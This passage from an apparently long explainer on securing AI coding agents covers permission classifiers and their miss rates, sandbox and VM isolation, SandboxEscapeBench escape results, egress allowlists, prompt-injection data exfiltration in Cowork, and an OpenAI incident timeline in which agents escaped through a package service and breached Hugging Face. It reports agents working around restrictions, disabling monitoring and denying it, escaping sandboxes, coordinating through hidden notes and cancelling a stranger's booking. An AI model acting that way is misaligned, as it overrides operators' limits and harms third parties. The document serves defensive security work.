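Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier in response to testing by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, which inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier's miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Part of the test used attacks Anthropic had never seen. Anthropic cautions that the 7% does not apply to ordinary traffic, because the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

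External testing on ambiguous tasks has produced much worse results. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites a miss rate as high as 81% for auto mode. In that testing, 36.8% of actions were outside the classifier's scope, so improving the classifier would not have helped with those.

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the checkers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, a coding agent from Alibaba. The test used 128 routine operations tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files, with deliberately vague wording. Claude Code's checker approved 13 of 24 out-of-scope acts (54%), Codex's 78 of 84 (93%) and Qwen Code's 28 of 35 (80%). The checkers also blocked 10% to 37% of authorised acts. None of them blocked out-of-scope acts significantly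 more often than authorised ones.

The main reason was missing information. For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope acts, neither the request nor the tools' output contained the rule that the act broke. A checker can't enforce a rule such as "only your own files" if nobody has stated it. When Yang and colleagues added one sentence stating the permitted scope, the checkers did far better on the same recorded acts. Claude Code's miss rate fell from 67% to 8%, and its false-block rate from 42% to 2%. (The 67% differs from the earlier 54% because the researchers ran the checker again, and its verdicts vary between runs.) Codex still missed 20% to 26%, and Qwen Code 20%.

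Replacing the checker with a stronger model did not help Codex or Qwen Code. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the checker, Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but only because the model refused to answer in the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. False blocks on a separate set of 224 authorised actions rose from 23 to 134.

The added sentence had an even larger effect on the agents. When the three agents repeated all the tasks with the scope stated, none proposed an out-of-scope act in 384 runs. The shop's developer would therefore gain more by writing "delete only the test orders I created" than by buying a better classifier. However, the researchers took their sentences from the benchmark's answer key, and a busy developer will sometimes leave out the condition that matters.

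### What a user would see

Suppose a team's agents propose 10,000 harmless commands and 20 overeager ones over several weeks. Suppose also that people approve 97% of all commands and refuse 13.6% of the dangerous ones, as they did in Anthropic's data, and that auto mode's published rates hold.

| Check | Harmless commands refused | Overeager commands stopped | Overeager commands that run |
|---|---|---|---|
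| A person approves every command | About 300 | About 3 | About 17 |
| Auto mode, at its published rates | 40 | About 17 | About 3 |
| Auto mode, with the 54% miss rate for vague requests | 40 or more | About 9 | About 11 |

With manual approval, the team answers 10,020 prompts, which takes about 14 hours at five seconds each. If the sandbox removes 84% of the prompts, about 1,600 remain, and answering them takes just over two hours.

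Auto mode issues about 57 blocks, of which 40 fall on harmless commands. The share of blocks that are justified is

(20 × 0.83) / (20 × 0.83 + 10,000 × 0.004) = 16.6 / 56.6 ≈ 29%

Seven in ten blocks would be unnecessary, even though the classifier judged 99.6% of harmless commands correctly. If a better model proposed only two overeager commands instead of 20, just 4% of blocks would be justified. Checks therefore look less useful when the agent is safer, which could tempt an operator to switch them off.

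Users notice few of these blocks because the agent usually finds another way to do the task. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about its customers, reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a block.

The roughly three overeager commands that run are harder to notice because a missed command produces no message. Anthropic's sample of overeager acts was so small that the published rate is consistent with two to six such commands.

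### Actions that come before the check

A check cannot stop what happens before it runs. When a user first opens a project in Claude Code, a dialog asks whether they trust the folder. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported three flaws that let code run before the user had consented. In each case, Claude Code processed material from the untrusted project before showing the dialog, so even a careful user had no chance to refuse.

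Anthropic fixed all three by postponing that processing until after the user accepts. It advises other developers to be as suspicious of opening a project or loading its settings as they are of a request from the internet. A better classifier would not have prevented these flaws, because it checks the agent's actions and the agent had not yet started. Running the whole program in a virtual machine would have limited the damage.

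### Checks that the agent can change or avoid

When auto mode blocks a command, it also instructs the agent to look for a safer path and not to work around the block. Nothing outside the model enforces that instruction. The classifier checks the agent's next attempt, but it may miss it. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of passing, an agent that kept trying for the same result would succeed 43% of the time before the three-block limit stopped it. The real figure is probably lower, because a classifier that blocked one version of a command will tend to block similar ones.

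Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases in most of which Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. The report groups them into four categories: using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, reaching data that required a token or a fee, and getting around limits in Claude's own web-fetching tool. Some cases involved websites of US government agencies. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that one of the forms was an invented tip to the police.

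Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the break-ins it had disclosed in July and September. But it still cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) also reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Unlike the restrictions that failed, this egress limit does not depend on the model's conduct.

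In the same month, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had weakened internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one agent then denied doing so (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

Operators can make checks harder to change. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) explains that a project's own settings files cannot turn on auto mode or the mode that skips permission checks, so neither a downloaded project nor an agent editing those files can loosen the checks that way. Auto mode's default rules also forbid the agent from changing its own permissions, but the classifier enforces that rule, so the rule fails whenever the classifier does. Settings that only an administrator can edit offer better protection.

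Another option is to end the task the first time an action is flagged, so the agent can't try again. In its own evaluations, Anthropic now runs a classifier that looks for attempts to escape the test environment. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Ending the task would be too disruptive for everyday coding, where most blocks are false alarms, but it suits actions that have no innocent explanation.

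### Whether a check that sometimes fails is worth having

When auto mode launched in March 2026, Willison wrote that he remained unconvinced by AI-based protections against prompt injection because they are "non-deterministic by nature". He wants coding agents to run by default in a sandbox that predictably restricts access to files and network connections. He also pointed out that auto mode lets agents install packages that a project already lists, so it would not protect a user if an attacker had tampered with one of them.

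The objection is strongest where an attacker can keep trying, since a 5% miss rate offers little protection against someone with a hundred attempts. It is also strong where one miss would be a disaster. But predictability alone is not enough, because a fixed rule, though predictable, will always let through a harmful command that its patterns don't cover.

Anthropic agrees with much of this. It describes auto mode as one layer of defence inside a sandbox and "not a substitute for one". Using both can stop more overeager commands than using either alone. Suppose the sandbox blocks 15 of the 20 overeager commands in the example, leaving five that use access the agent needs for its work. If the classifier misses 17% of those, fewer than one runs on average. With the sandbox alone, all five would run, and with the classifier alone, between three and four of the 20 would.

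This calculation assumes that the classifier judges those five as accurately as any others. It may be less accurate on them, because an act that uses permitted access for a related purpose looks much like legitimate work. For example, the sandbox has to let the agent reach the shared test database, and the request did mention deleting orders.

Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves when it changes important production systems. An engineer at Gusto told Vorwerck that he does this when a session touches live infrastructure. This advice can still make sense even though people caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands in an experiment, if they review only a few commands and know that each one matters. Operators should therefore save approval prompts for actions that are hard to reverse and leave the rest to the sandbox and the classifier.

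### Which failures a check stops

Checks are most useful against overeager acts, since a classifier can compare what the agent is doing with what the user requested. Evidence from real use also favours auto mode over approval prompts. Anthropic found that, among sessions its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap.

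Checks catch a mistake only if the command reveals it. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two cases in which auto mode allowed the exact command the user had requested. One was a deployment tool that also overwrote the project's source code, and the other was a database update that also deleted three tables. The paper proposes giving the approver a short report of the command's effects, gathered in a sandbox. The report gave the approver grounds to block both commands, and the agent then finished each task safely. A decision took about three seconds, roughly as long as without the report.

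Claude Code has several defenses against prompt injection. A separate detector scans tool output and adds a warning if it finds suspicious text, the model may ignore the injected instruction, and the classifier judges any resulting action. Trajectory Labs, a company hired by Anthropic, ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each against three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. However, only 0.09% succeeded with the permission checks off, so the models' own resistance explains most of this result. In Codex, where the model was more vulnerable, the success rate was 19% with full access and 5.8% with automatic review. The attacks were designed for an older Claude model, so an attacker who adapted them to the current systems might do better.

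Approval prompts are no better than classifiers at stopping harmful requests, because the person who made the request is also the one who approves the action. Anthropic has added a category of "hard denies", actions that the classifier should block even if the user insists, mainly sending code or secrets to outside destinations. A hard deny may make a careless or deceived user stop and think, but a malicious user can leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

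Checks can also stop an agent from crossing some boundaries through paths that remain open. When an upload to an internal drive failed at Anthropic, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, and auto mode blocked the attempt. The site remained reachable, so stopping another such attempt would again depend on the classifier. Software flaws are harder for checks to guard against, because a command that triggers one may look ordinary, and the flaw may be in the checking program itself.

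## Isolation: process sandboxes, containers and virtual machines

Isolation limits what a command can do once it has passed any checks. The strength of this isolation depends mainly on how much software the agent shares with the host machine, because a flaw in that software may let the agent escape.

### The kernel

The kernel is the core of an operating system and controls the memory, disks and network hardware. Every other program runs as one or more processes. To open a file, start another program or send data, a process must send the kernel a request called a system call. When the shop's agent runs the failing delivery-date test, the test program makes a system call to open the file with the date calculation, and the kernel allows or denies the call based on that process's permissions.

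An agent cannot persuade a kernel to lift a restriction, but it may be able to exploit a bug. The Linux kernel is a very large program that accepts several hundred kinds of request, known as system calls, and the code for any of them may contain a bug. A process that triggers the wrong bug can gain the kernel's own powers and bypass every limit that kernel enforces. Forms of isolation therefore differ mainly in which requests an agent can make and which kernel handles them.

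### Four levels of isolation

In July 2026, The Stack reported on a talk by OpenAI engineer Abhishek Bhardwaj, who compared ways of running an agent's commands. He began with no isolation, where commands run as ordinary processes on the host (the real computer). This is fast but exposes the host's kernel directly.

A *process sandbox* attaches restrictions to those processes. Claude Code uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. Commands start with almost no delay, but the agent still works on the developer's real computer. Claude Code's defaults let it read most files, so the shop's agent could open a list of passwords even though it could not change the list. Claude Code itself runs outside the sandbox and decides for each command whether to apply it. Anthropic warns that a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user's approval can lead to a command running without the sandbox.

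In a *container* on Linux, namespaces hide the host's other processes, files and networks. Control groups cap processor time and memory, and a filter called seccomp can block chosen system calls. The shop's agent would see the project folder and the tools installed in the container, but not the developer's other files unless someone had connected them. All containers on a machine share the host's kernel, so one kernel flaw can let a program escape from any of them. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) notes that much open-source agent software relies on Docker, a common container system, for its speed and compatibility.

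*gVisor*, an open-source tool developed at Google, adds an intermediary kernel, a program that intercepts many of the container's system calls before they reach the host's kernel. An attacker might have to take over gVisor and then find a second flaw in the host. Intercepting calls slows down programs that make many of them, and some software does not run under gVisor. Anthropic uses gVisor when Claude runs code in claude.ai, its chat product. Each container there lasts for one session and has no access to the user's computer.

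A *virtual machine* has its own complete kernel, called the guest kernel. A hypervisor uses processor features to isolate the guest from the host. An agent that takes over the guest kernel still controls only the guest. To reach the host, it must also exploit a flaw in the hypervisor or in the software that emulates hardware, such as a disk or network card, for the guest.

On Linux, operators often combine the hypervisor KVM with QEMU, which emulates the hardware. QEMU supports many devices, and each one an operator enables gives the guest more code to attack. MicroVMs such as Firecracker support only a few devices. *Tide* (2026) reports that cloud platforms for agents, including Amazon's AgentCore and E2B, now prefer microVMs because these platforms run many customers' agents on one host and need a stronger boundary than a shared kernel. Bhardwaj also favoured microVMs but said that escape,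 though much harder, is still possible.

Slimmer virtual machines do not suit every job. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* used KVM with QEMU because its experiments required graphics processors, Windows guests and folders that the hypervisor kept read-only.

| Isolation | What the agent can still reach | Software that must be free of exploitable flaws | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | With Claude Code's defaults, most files for reading and the project folder for writing | The host's kernel, the sandbox program and the harness that applies it | Very little delay |
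| Container | Whatever the operator has put in it or connected to it | The host's kernel and the container software | A short start-up and careful configuration |
| Container with gVisor | The same as in a container | gVisor and the host's kernel, though an escape may need a flaw in each | Slower system calls and some incompatible programs |
| Virtual machine | The guest and any connected folders | The hypervisor and the imitated hardware | Starting a second kernel and giving it memory |

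Virtual machines also make monitoring harder. Security teams at companies evaluating Anthropic's Cowork product complained that their monitoring software could not detect activity inside its virtual machine.

### SandboxEscapeBench

UK AISI published SandboxEscapeBench in March 2026 to measure how well agents can break out of containers. The agent gets a command line inside a container and is told to escape and read a file on the host, and that it has permission to do so. The results therefore measure agents' ability to escape, not their propensity to try without being asked.

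The researchers put each container inside a virtual machine with no known vulnerabilities and placed the target file in that virtual machine, so an agent that escapes the container and finds the file is still confined. Even so, models found four unintended routes during development, some of them through default settings. The researchers closed these routes before the final tests.

Each of the 18 tasks contains a deliberate weakness. Four tasks concern the software that manages groups of containers, eight concern the software that runs a container or the privileges the container receives, and six concern the kernel. An expert rated the tasks from 1 to 5 by how long a security professional would need, and two other experts largely agreed. The easiest tasks take less than ten minutes and the hardest take one to two hours.

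In the first round, each model made five attempts at each task. Marchand and colleagues allowed 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 40% of attempts at level 3 and in none at levels 4 and 5. Opus 4.5 scored 49% overall, so it must have succeeded in practically every attempt at the six easiest tasks.

The researchers then tested newer models with a limit of 100 million tokens. The table's success rates for these models are calculated from their failure counts, assuming 90 attempts each.

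| Model | Token limit per attempt | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.5 million | 16% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.5 million | 18% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.5 million | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5 million | 49% |
| GPT-5 | 2.5 million | 50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | About 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | About 66% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 100 million | About 67% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | About 84% |

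Mythos Preview solved every task at least once. Anthropic announced it less than five months after releasing Opus 4.5, which had not solved any of the five hardest tasks. The updated paper also gives Opus 4.5 a score of 56%, which matches ten of the 18 tasks and so probably counts tasks solved at least once. The newer models could use 40 times as many tokens, which accounts for some of the gain. In the first round, success rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the token limit.

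Mythos Preview might have scored even higher if it had not broken its own environment. In all 14 of its failures, the sandbox stopped responding, usually after a destructive escape attempt. The researchers counted these crashes as failures because in real use a crash would end the agent's run and attract attention. The crashes also mean that the benchmark can no longer distinguish much between the strongest models.

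GPT-5.2 may have scored low partly because it refused some tasks. It stopped before using up its tokens in 92% of its failures, and about 46% of its attempts contained language that resembled a refusal. Marchand and colleagues suggest that changes in training may have made it a weaker agent, but they had no access to details of the training. Operators should not treat 27% as the upper limit of the model's ability.

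Many runs cost about a dollar each, so an attacker could make 20 attempts for about $20. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, there would be about an 88% chance that at least one would succeed.

### Misconfigurations, known flaws and new flaws

The easiest tasks reproduce common configuration mistakes, such as a container with far more privileges than it needs. Other tasks use flaws in the kernel or container software that researchers have already disclosed and that a patch can fix. Neither better settings nor existing patches protect against flaws that the software's maintainers do not yet know about.

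SandboxEscapeBench deliberately excludes new flaws because a fixed set of weaknesses makes models easier to compare. UK AISI reports that every successful breakout in the original tests used a previously disclosed vulnerability. The scores therefore show how poorly a misconfigured or outdated container holds a capable agent. They do not give an escape rate for a correctly configured, fully patched container.

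Finding the weakness was often a large part of the difficulty. Opus 4.5 roughly doubled its success on hard tasks when told which weakness was present, though GPT-5 improved little. The agents had internet access but no search tool, so an agent that can search for published flaws might do better.

Marchand and colleagues recommend treating ordinary Docker isolation as insufficient by default. Their evidence comes only from containers with deliberate weaknesses, but few operators can be sure that their own containers have none. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, whose guidance the paper cites, recommends a hypervisor as the minimum, with a container inside it to remove unnecessary privileges. For an agent that must pass both, the chance of getting out is

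P(escape) = P(leaves the container) × P(leaves the virtual machine, having left the container)

If a model escapes a weak container 84% of the time, the virtual machine around that container provides nearly all the protection. Two containers on the same host would help much less than a container inside a virtual machine, because a single kernel flaw could let the model escape both containers.

### Did standard isolation software hold?

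In May 2026, Anthropic reviewed the security of its agent products over the previous two years. It concluded that "the standard primitives held while our own work around them exposed flaws". The standard primitives included hypervisors, system call filters and container software. The most serious failure was in a network proxy that Anthropic had written itself. The company's explanation is that established software has survived far more attacks than anything a team builds for its own product.

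A month earlier, however, Anthropic had described a sandbox escape in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a published report on the model's testing. A simulated user told an earlier version of the model to break out of a secured computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. The model gained broad internet access from a system that should have reached only a few services, and the researcher learned of the escape from an unexpected email. Without being asked, the model then published details of its method on several obscure but public websites.

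The model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, were on a separate system, and the model did not show that it could reach them or any of Anthropic's internal systems. Anthropic does not name the isolation software involved, so it is unclear which level failed. The case also comes from a test, while the conclusion in May concerned released products. Still, the test showed that a capable model, when told to try, could defeat a sandbox its developer considered secure.

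CyberInsider reports that Artem Dinaburg, a researcher at the security company Trail of Bits, told GPT 5.6-Cyber to escape from an ordinary virtual machine, and that it did so repeatedly, first through known flaws and later through new ones. In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, Bruce Schneier (2026) quotes Dinaburg's conclusion that an off-the-shelf virtual machine is "not enough to contain a modern, cyber-capable AI agent".

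| | Anthropic's review, May 2026 | Dinaburg's test, published by September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude models in released products | GPT 5.6-Cyber, in a preview version |
| Isolation | Process sandboxes, gVisor, and hypervisors from Apple and Microsoft | KVM and QEMU on Linux |
| Threat | Mistakes, careless users and outside attackers | An agent that worked for hours to get out |
| Evidence | Incidents over about two years | Repeated escapes in one researcher's test |

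The two findings are compatible. Anthropic reported that it had seen no failure of the standard software in its products, but few if any agents in those products were trying to break a hypervisor, so this is weak evidence about an agent skilled at finding flaws and set on escaping. Dinaburg showed that such an agent can break one common configuration, but not that it can break the others.

SC Media reports that the agent found another way out of that configuration even after updates to the virtual machine software, although one of the flaws it used already had a fix that had not yet reached the Linux distribution. A comment under Schneier's post quotes Dinaburg as saying that the agent locked up a machine running Firecracker but could not escape from it, though it might have done so with more time. An operator who relies on Firecracker should therefore still plan for an agent that can take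 the whole host offline.

The results cast more doubt on Anthropic's explanation than on its observations. QEMU is also old, widely used software that many people have attacked, yet its isolation failed. Age and scrutiny presumably help, but the amount of code a guest can reach matters too. As Dinaburg noted, even a harmless-looking feature such as a display adds code that an agent can attack.

An incident at OpenAI shows that agents can break through isolation outside a planned escape test. In July 2026, agents in a cybersecurity evaluation reached the internet through a flaw in an internal package service and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, also describes breaches of virtual machines and containers. On 9 July, two agents separately gained administrator rights in the virtual machine around their sandbox. Ten days later,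 agents used a publicly known kernel flaw to escape one of the package service's containers and take over the machine beneath it. These breaches weaken The Stack's earlier conclusion, based on OpenAI's first disclosures, that the design of the sandboxes had not been the problem because the agents had reached the internet through the package service.

OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses in released products, and an unreleased research model carried out most of the activity. The agents attacked these systems while looking for ways to complete their assigned exercises, though nobody had told them to. OpenAI has since required the workloads in that research environment to run in microVMs and added separate network restrictions at the sandbox and cluster levels. For operators of similar agents, the evidence supports using a microVM that has few devices and is updated promptly, plus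 at least one barrier that does not depend on the microVM.

### Moving the supervisor out of reach

*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a barrier for when an agent has already taken over its virtual machine. The design assumes that the host's operating system and hypervisor may be hostile too. It keeps the agent from reaching the supervisor, the program that checks the agent's file and network requests, holds its credentials and keeps its logs.

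Airlock runs the agent and the supervisor in two confidential virtual machines. The processor and a small layer of trusted firmware protect each machine's memory from the other machine and from the host. The agent's machine has no independent access to a disk or the network. Every file and network request goes to the supervisor's machine, which applies the operator's policy and records the request. For the shop, the supervisor could hold the password to the package registry and use it for approved downloads without showing it to the agent.

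This reduces the amount of software the operator has to trust, but the processor, the firmware and everything in the supervisor's machine must still work correctly. Airlock also cannot determine whether the agent has a good reason for an action that the policy allows. On a development board, the prototype reduced file performance by less than 15% but cut network bandwidth by half or more. The researchers expect the bandwidth loss to have little effect on typical agent tasks. The prototype is built on Arm's confidential computing technology, and versions for AMD and Intel processors would need those companies' cooperation.

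### What sound isolation leaves open

Even perfect isolation does not protect files that the operator has given to the agent, such as last year's sales figures in the shop's project folder. The agent reaches these files through a mount, which makes part of the host's disk available inside the sandbox.

Operators can limit the damage by choosing what the mount allows. Cowork offers read-only access, read and write access, and a setting that allows writing but not deleting. The last setting would stop an agent from deleting the sales file, but presumably not from overwriting its contents. Mounting the original as read-only and giving the agent a copy to edit is safer. The software that enforces these limits also has to follow links before approving a file path, because a link inside a permitted folder can point to a file outside it.

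Files the agent writes can also do harm after they leave the sandbox. The shop's agent might change a build script as a normal part of fixing the delivery dates. If the developer later runs that script on their own computer, the agent's code will have all of the developer's access, even though the agent never broke out of the sandbox.

The Claude Code flaws that took effect before the trust dialog show how easily this can happen. Rashidi confirmed one that could send out data, including the user's Anthropic access keys. The danger there came from a stranger's project, but an agent that can edit a project can also write files that other programs run automatically. Developers can reduce the risk by testing the agent's code inside the sandbox and making such files read-only. They should also review any changes to those files before running anything outside the sandbox.

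Anthropic warns that injected text can survive in an agent's saved memory or in a project's instruction file. Deleting the old sandbox does not protect later agents if their new sandbox loads the same file.

Isolation also does not prevent an agent from learning about its surroundings. UK AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes an experiment in which researchers put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on their research platform and told it to find out how and why they had deployed it. At first, the agent's only network access was to internal proxies that connected it to language models.

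OpenClaw identified the institute, the full name of an employee and the cloud provider, and it described part of the internal network. It also reconstructed a timeline of the institute's research from a list of more than a thousand model names. Much of this information was in ordinary configuration data. The researchers tightened the sandbox after each round, but the agent repeatedly found other ways to recover the same facts.

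The researchers had asked the agent to investigate, so the experiment does not show how often agents look for such information unprompted. Given what the agent found, though, operators should assume an agent can learn whatever its environment contains, including usernames and internal server names. The agent also concluded that it was being tested, which could change how it behaves. Removing more details may not prevent this, because an unusually empty environment can also suggest a test. An agent allowed to contact outside services may also include what it has learned in its requests, either because of a prompt injection or through its own reasoning.

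## Egress limits: controlling what leaves the environment

An agent can stay inside its sandbox and still do harm over the network connection its operator gave it. Egress limits can keep stolen data from reaching an attacker even when the agent fully obeys the attacker, but only if nobody can misuse the connections still open.

### From open internet to no network

Most tasks need some network access. The shop's agent had to download a calendar package before it could fix the delivery dates, and testing live delivery times would require access to the courier's website. Operators can grant network access in four forms, listed from loosest to strictest.

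| Form | What it restricts | What the shop's agent could do |
|---|---|---|
| Open internet | Nothing | Download the package, and send any file it can read to any address |
| Allowlist enforced by a proxy | Destinations | Contact only the registry and the courier, but use every function they offer |
| Allowlist tied to credentials or operations | Destinations, accounts and kinds of request | Download packages but not publish them, and use the shop's courier account but no other |
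| No network | All traffic | Use only the packages the developer installed beforehand |

An operator can tie an allowlist to credentials by keeping the keys in the proxy. The agent sends a request without a key, and the proxy adds the right one if the request is acceptable. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI, 2026), an industry group, recommends this over giving the agent the keys, because the agent then has no keys to leak.

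Environments described as having "no network" are rarely fully isolated, because operators often leave internal services, such as a software package repository, within the agent's reach. If such a service has its own internet connection, the agent may be able to reach the internet through it.

### What a proxy can inspect

Most web traffic is encrypted between the program that sends it and the server that receives it. A simple proxy that passes the encrypted connection along can see the destination's name and how much data goes there and when, but not the account, the type of request or the content. If the shop allows a code-hosting site, such a proxy can hardly distinguish an agent that downloads a library from one that uploads the customer list. Volume is a weak clue because a password is only a few dozen characters long.

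An operator can also have the proxy decrypt the traffic, check it and encrypt it again. The proxy can then distinguish read requests from write requests and one account from another. But it handles every secret that passes through it, which makes it a target for attackers.

Even with decryption, the proxy can't catch every leak. An agent may have encoded the data so that no filter detects it. The proxy also can't identify whose orders led to a request, track data after an approved server receives it, or inspect traffic that takes another route.

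### A tricked employee and four tiers

In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher playing the attacker in an internal exercise emailed an employee a prompt and asked them to run it in Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine setup work, but one step told Claude to read the file with the employee's cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address. The employee ran it. Anthropic then tried the same prompt 25 times, and Claude sent out the credentials in 24 of them. With so few tries, the true rate for this prompt could plausibly be anywhere from about 80% to nearly 100%.

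Instructions were unlikely to prevent this, since the harmful order was itself an instruction. A company-wide rule against sending credentials anywhere might have lowered the rate, but Anthropic does not report testing one.

Action checks had little basis for blocking the transfer either, because the employee had already decided to run the task and the transfer matched what they had asked for. Anthropic observes that a human contractor with the same script would have done the same. Auto mode's hard denies cover this case, but the classifier that enforces them can miss such transfers.

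Isolation would have worked if it had kept the credentials file out of reach, but Claude Code can read that file by default. An operator has to block access to the file's folder explicitly or keep the credentials off the machine.

An egress limit would have blocked the transfer of the credentials, whatever the reason for it. Claude Code's sandbox denies network access by default, so a command inside it could have read the credentials but not sent them to an unapproved address.

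Either limit would have been enough in this exercise, but they have different weaknesses. A file limit protects only the files the operator thought to block, while an egress limit protects every file, but only against destinations the operator has not approved. Using both also protects against some mistakes in setting up either one.

After the exercise, Anthropic staff shared the working prompt on Slack, the company's internal chat service, and someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. The attack had depended on deceiving an employee, but the prompt could now reach agents as ordinary prompt injection. Anthropic added a marker to the discussion so it would notice if an agent picked up the text.

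### Data that left through an approved domain

Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine and by default lets it contact only domains on an allowlist. Willison (2026) notes that this list is there to stop prompt injections from sending out users' data. However, an attacker who knows an allowlist can try to send data to a destination on it, and Cowork's list has to include Anthropic's own domain because Cowork cannot work without it.

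Suppose the shop's owner asks Cowork to sort a folder of supplier invoices, and one invoice contains hidden instructions and a key to an attacker's Anthropic account. In the attack that outside researchers disclosed, Claude followed such instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to the attacker's account. The proxy allowed the upload because Anthropic's domain was on its list of approved destinations.

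Researchers had already warned about this weakness. *Claude Pirate*, a 2025 report from the security blog Embrace The Red, examined a setting for Claude's code environment called "Package managers only". Its short list of approved domains began with Anthropic's own, which also accepted file uploads. *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, by the security company PromptArmor, then demonstrated the attack on Cowork two days after the product's release in January 2026. Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026) reports that, according to PromptArmor, Anthropic had acknowledged the flaw in Claude Code but not fixed it, and had advised users to keep sensitive files away from Cowork. This advice depends on every user remembering it and knowing which files are sensitive.

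Anthropic used to treat an allowlist as a filter on destinations. It now describes one as a "capability grant", because approving a domain makes every function on that domain available to an attacker. By approving its own domain, Anthropic had allowed uploads to anyone's Anthropic account. The shop's package registry poses the same risk. A registry accepts uploads as well as the downloads developers associate with it, which is how Mythos 5 could publish a malicious package during Anthropic's evaluations.

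To fix Cowork, Anthropic added a proxy that decrypts traffic to Anthropic's domain. The proxy passes only requests that carry the session's token, a temporary key for that virtual machine, so it rejects an attacker's key even if that key is valid. It also blocks a type of request that would make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere.

This proxy runs inside the virtual machine, on the agent's side of the boundary, because Anthropic's servers cannot distinguish Cowork's requests from other customers' requests. An agent that gained administrator rights there might be able to disable the proxy, and the outer allowlist would still pass traffic to Anthropic's domain. The fix is therefore better suited to an agent that an attacker has misled than to one that is skilled at breaking software.

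Even the connection to the model can give an agent a way out of its environment. CoSAI describes a test of nine models in a hardened sandbox where the only permitted connection was to the model service. Some agents reached outside websites through web features that the service offered. CoSAI concludes that operators should treat every permitted channel as a possible way out.

### Reaching a service and having authority there

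Restricting an agent's accounts and operations does not settle what it may do with the account it has. CoSAI discusses an Australian case from August 2026 in which a consumer agent built on Claude was booking a gym class for its user. The agent discovered that the gym's booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation, and it cancelled a stranger's place without being asked.

No sandbox or allowlist would have helped, because the agent needed the booking system to do its job. CoSAI distinguishes whether an agent can reach a service from what it is authorized to do there. The gym agent's operator had settled only whether it could reach the booking system. CoSAI proposes that every permission name the person the agent acts for, the action, the specific thing it affects and any conditions. If an agent hands work to another agent, the second should never receive more authority than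 the first.

At the shop, this would mean giving the agent a courier key that can look up delivery times for the shop's own parcels but cannot redirect them. The courier would have to offer such a key, and many services offer only full access. The shop could instead have its proxy refuse requests that change a delivery, but the proxy would have to be configured with enough detail about the courier's system to recognise them.

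A valid key also isn't enough to establish authority. The attacker's key in the Cowork case was valid, and so were many of the keys that OpenAI's agents used in July 2026.

### A package service as the way out

The largest known failure of an egress limit began in OpenAI's research environment. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which agents must use a specified flaw to break into software and retrieve a hidden code called a flag. The agents worked in containers without direct internet access, but they could install packages from an internally hosted copy of Artifactory, JFrog's package manager. Artifactory could contact the internet to fetch packages.

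According to OpenAI's technical report, this design was meant to let agents install software while reducing their direct access to the outside. But every agent could reach a complex program that had internet access. The agents used previously unknown flaws in this program to reach the internet, then combined exposed user credentials with further flaws to enter Hugging Face's systems.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
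|---|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, one left a note in the package service asking other agents for a missing file | Did not yet know of the notes |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the service | An internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access around this time |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights over the service | Investigated an alert, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
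| 4–7 July | Sent so much traffic that the service crashed | Found the administrator-level break-in, rebuilt the service and resumed testing |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again and set up new message boards | Did not notice |
| 11–13 July | Ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, which process datasets | Did not notice |
| 19–21 July | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | Received an alert, stopped the test, linked it to Hugging Face and went public |

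OpenAI's direct controls on outgoing traffic worked at least once. On 9 July, they blocked an agent's attempt to reach the internet, but the agent then reached it through the package service. Agents first used the rebuilt service to reach the internet less than two days after it came online.

At Hugging Face, the agents went from running commands on one worker to having administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. They downloaded four private code repositories and obtained some internal data. They also took over a testing application belonging to a customer of the cloud provider Modal and used it to launch further activity. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

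### How isolated agents worked together

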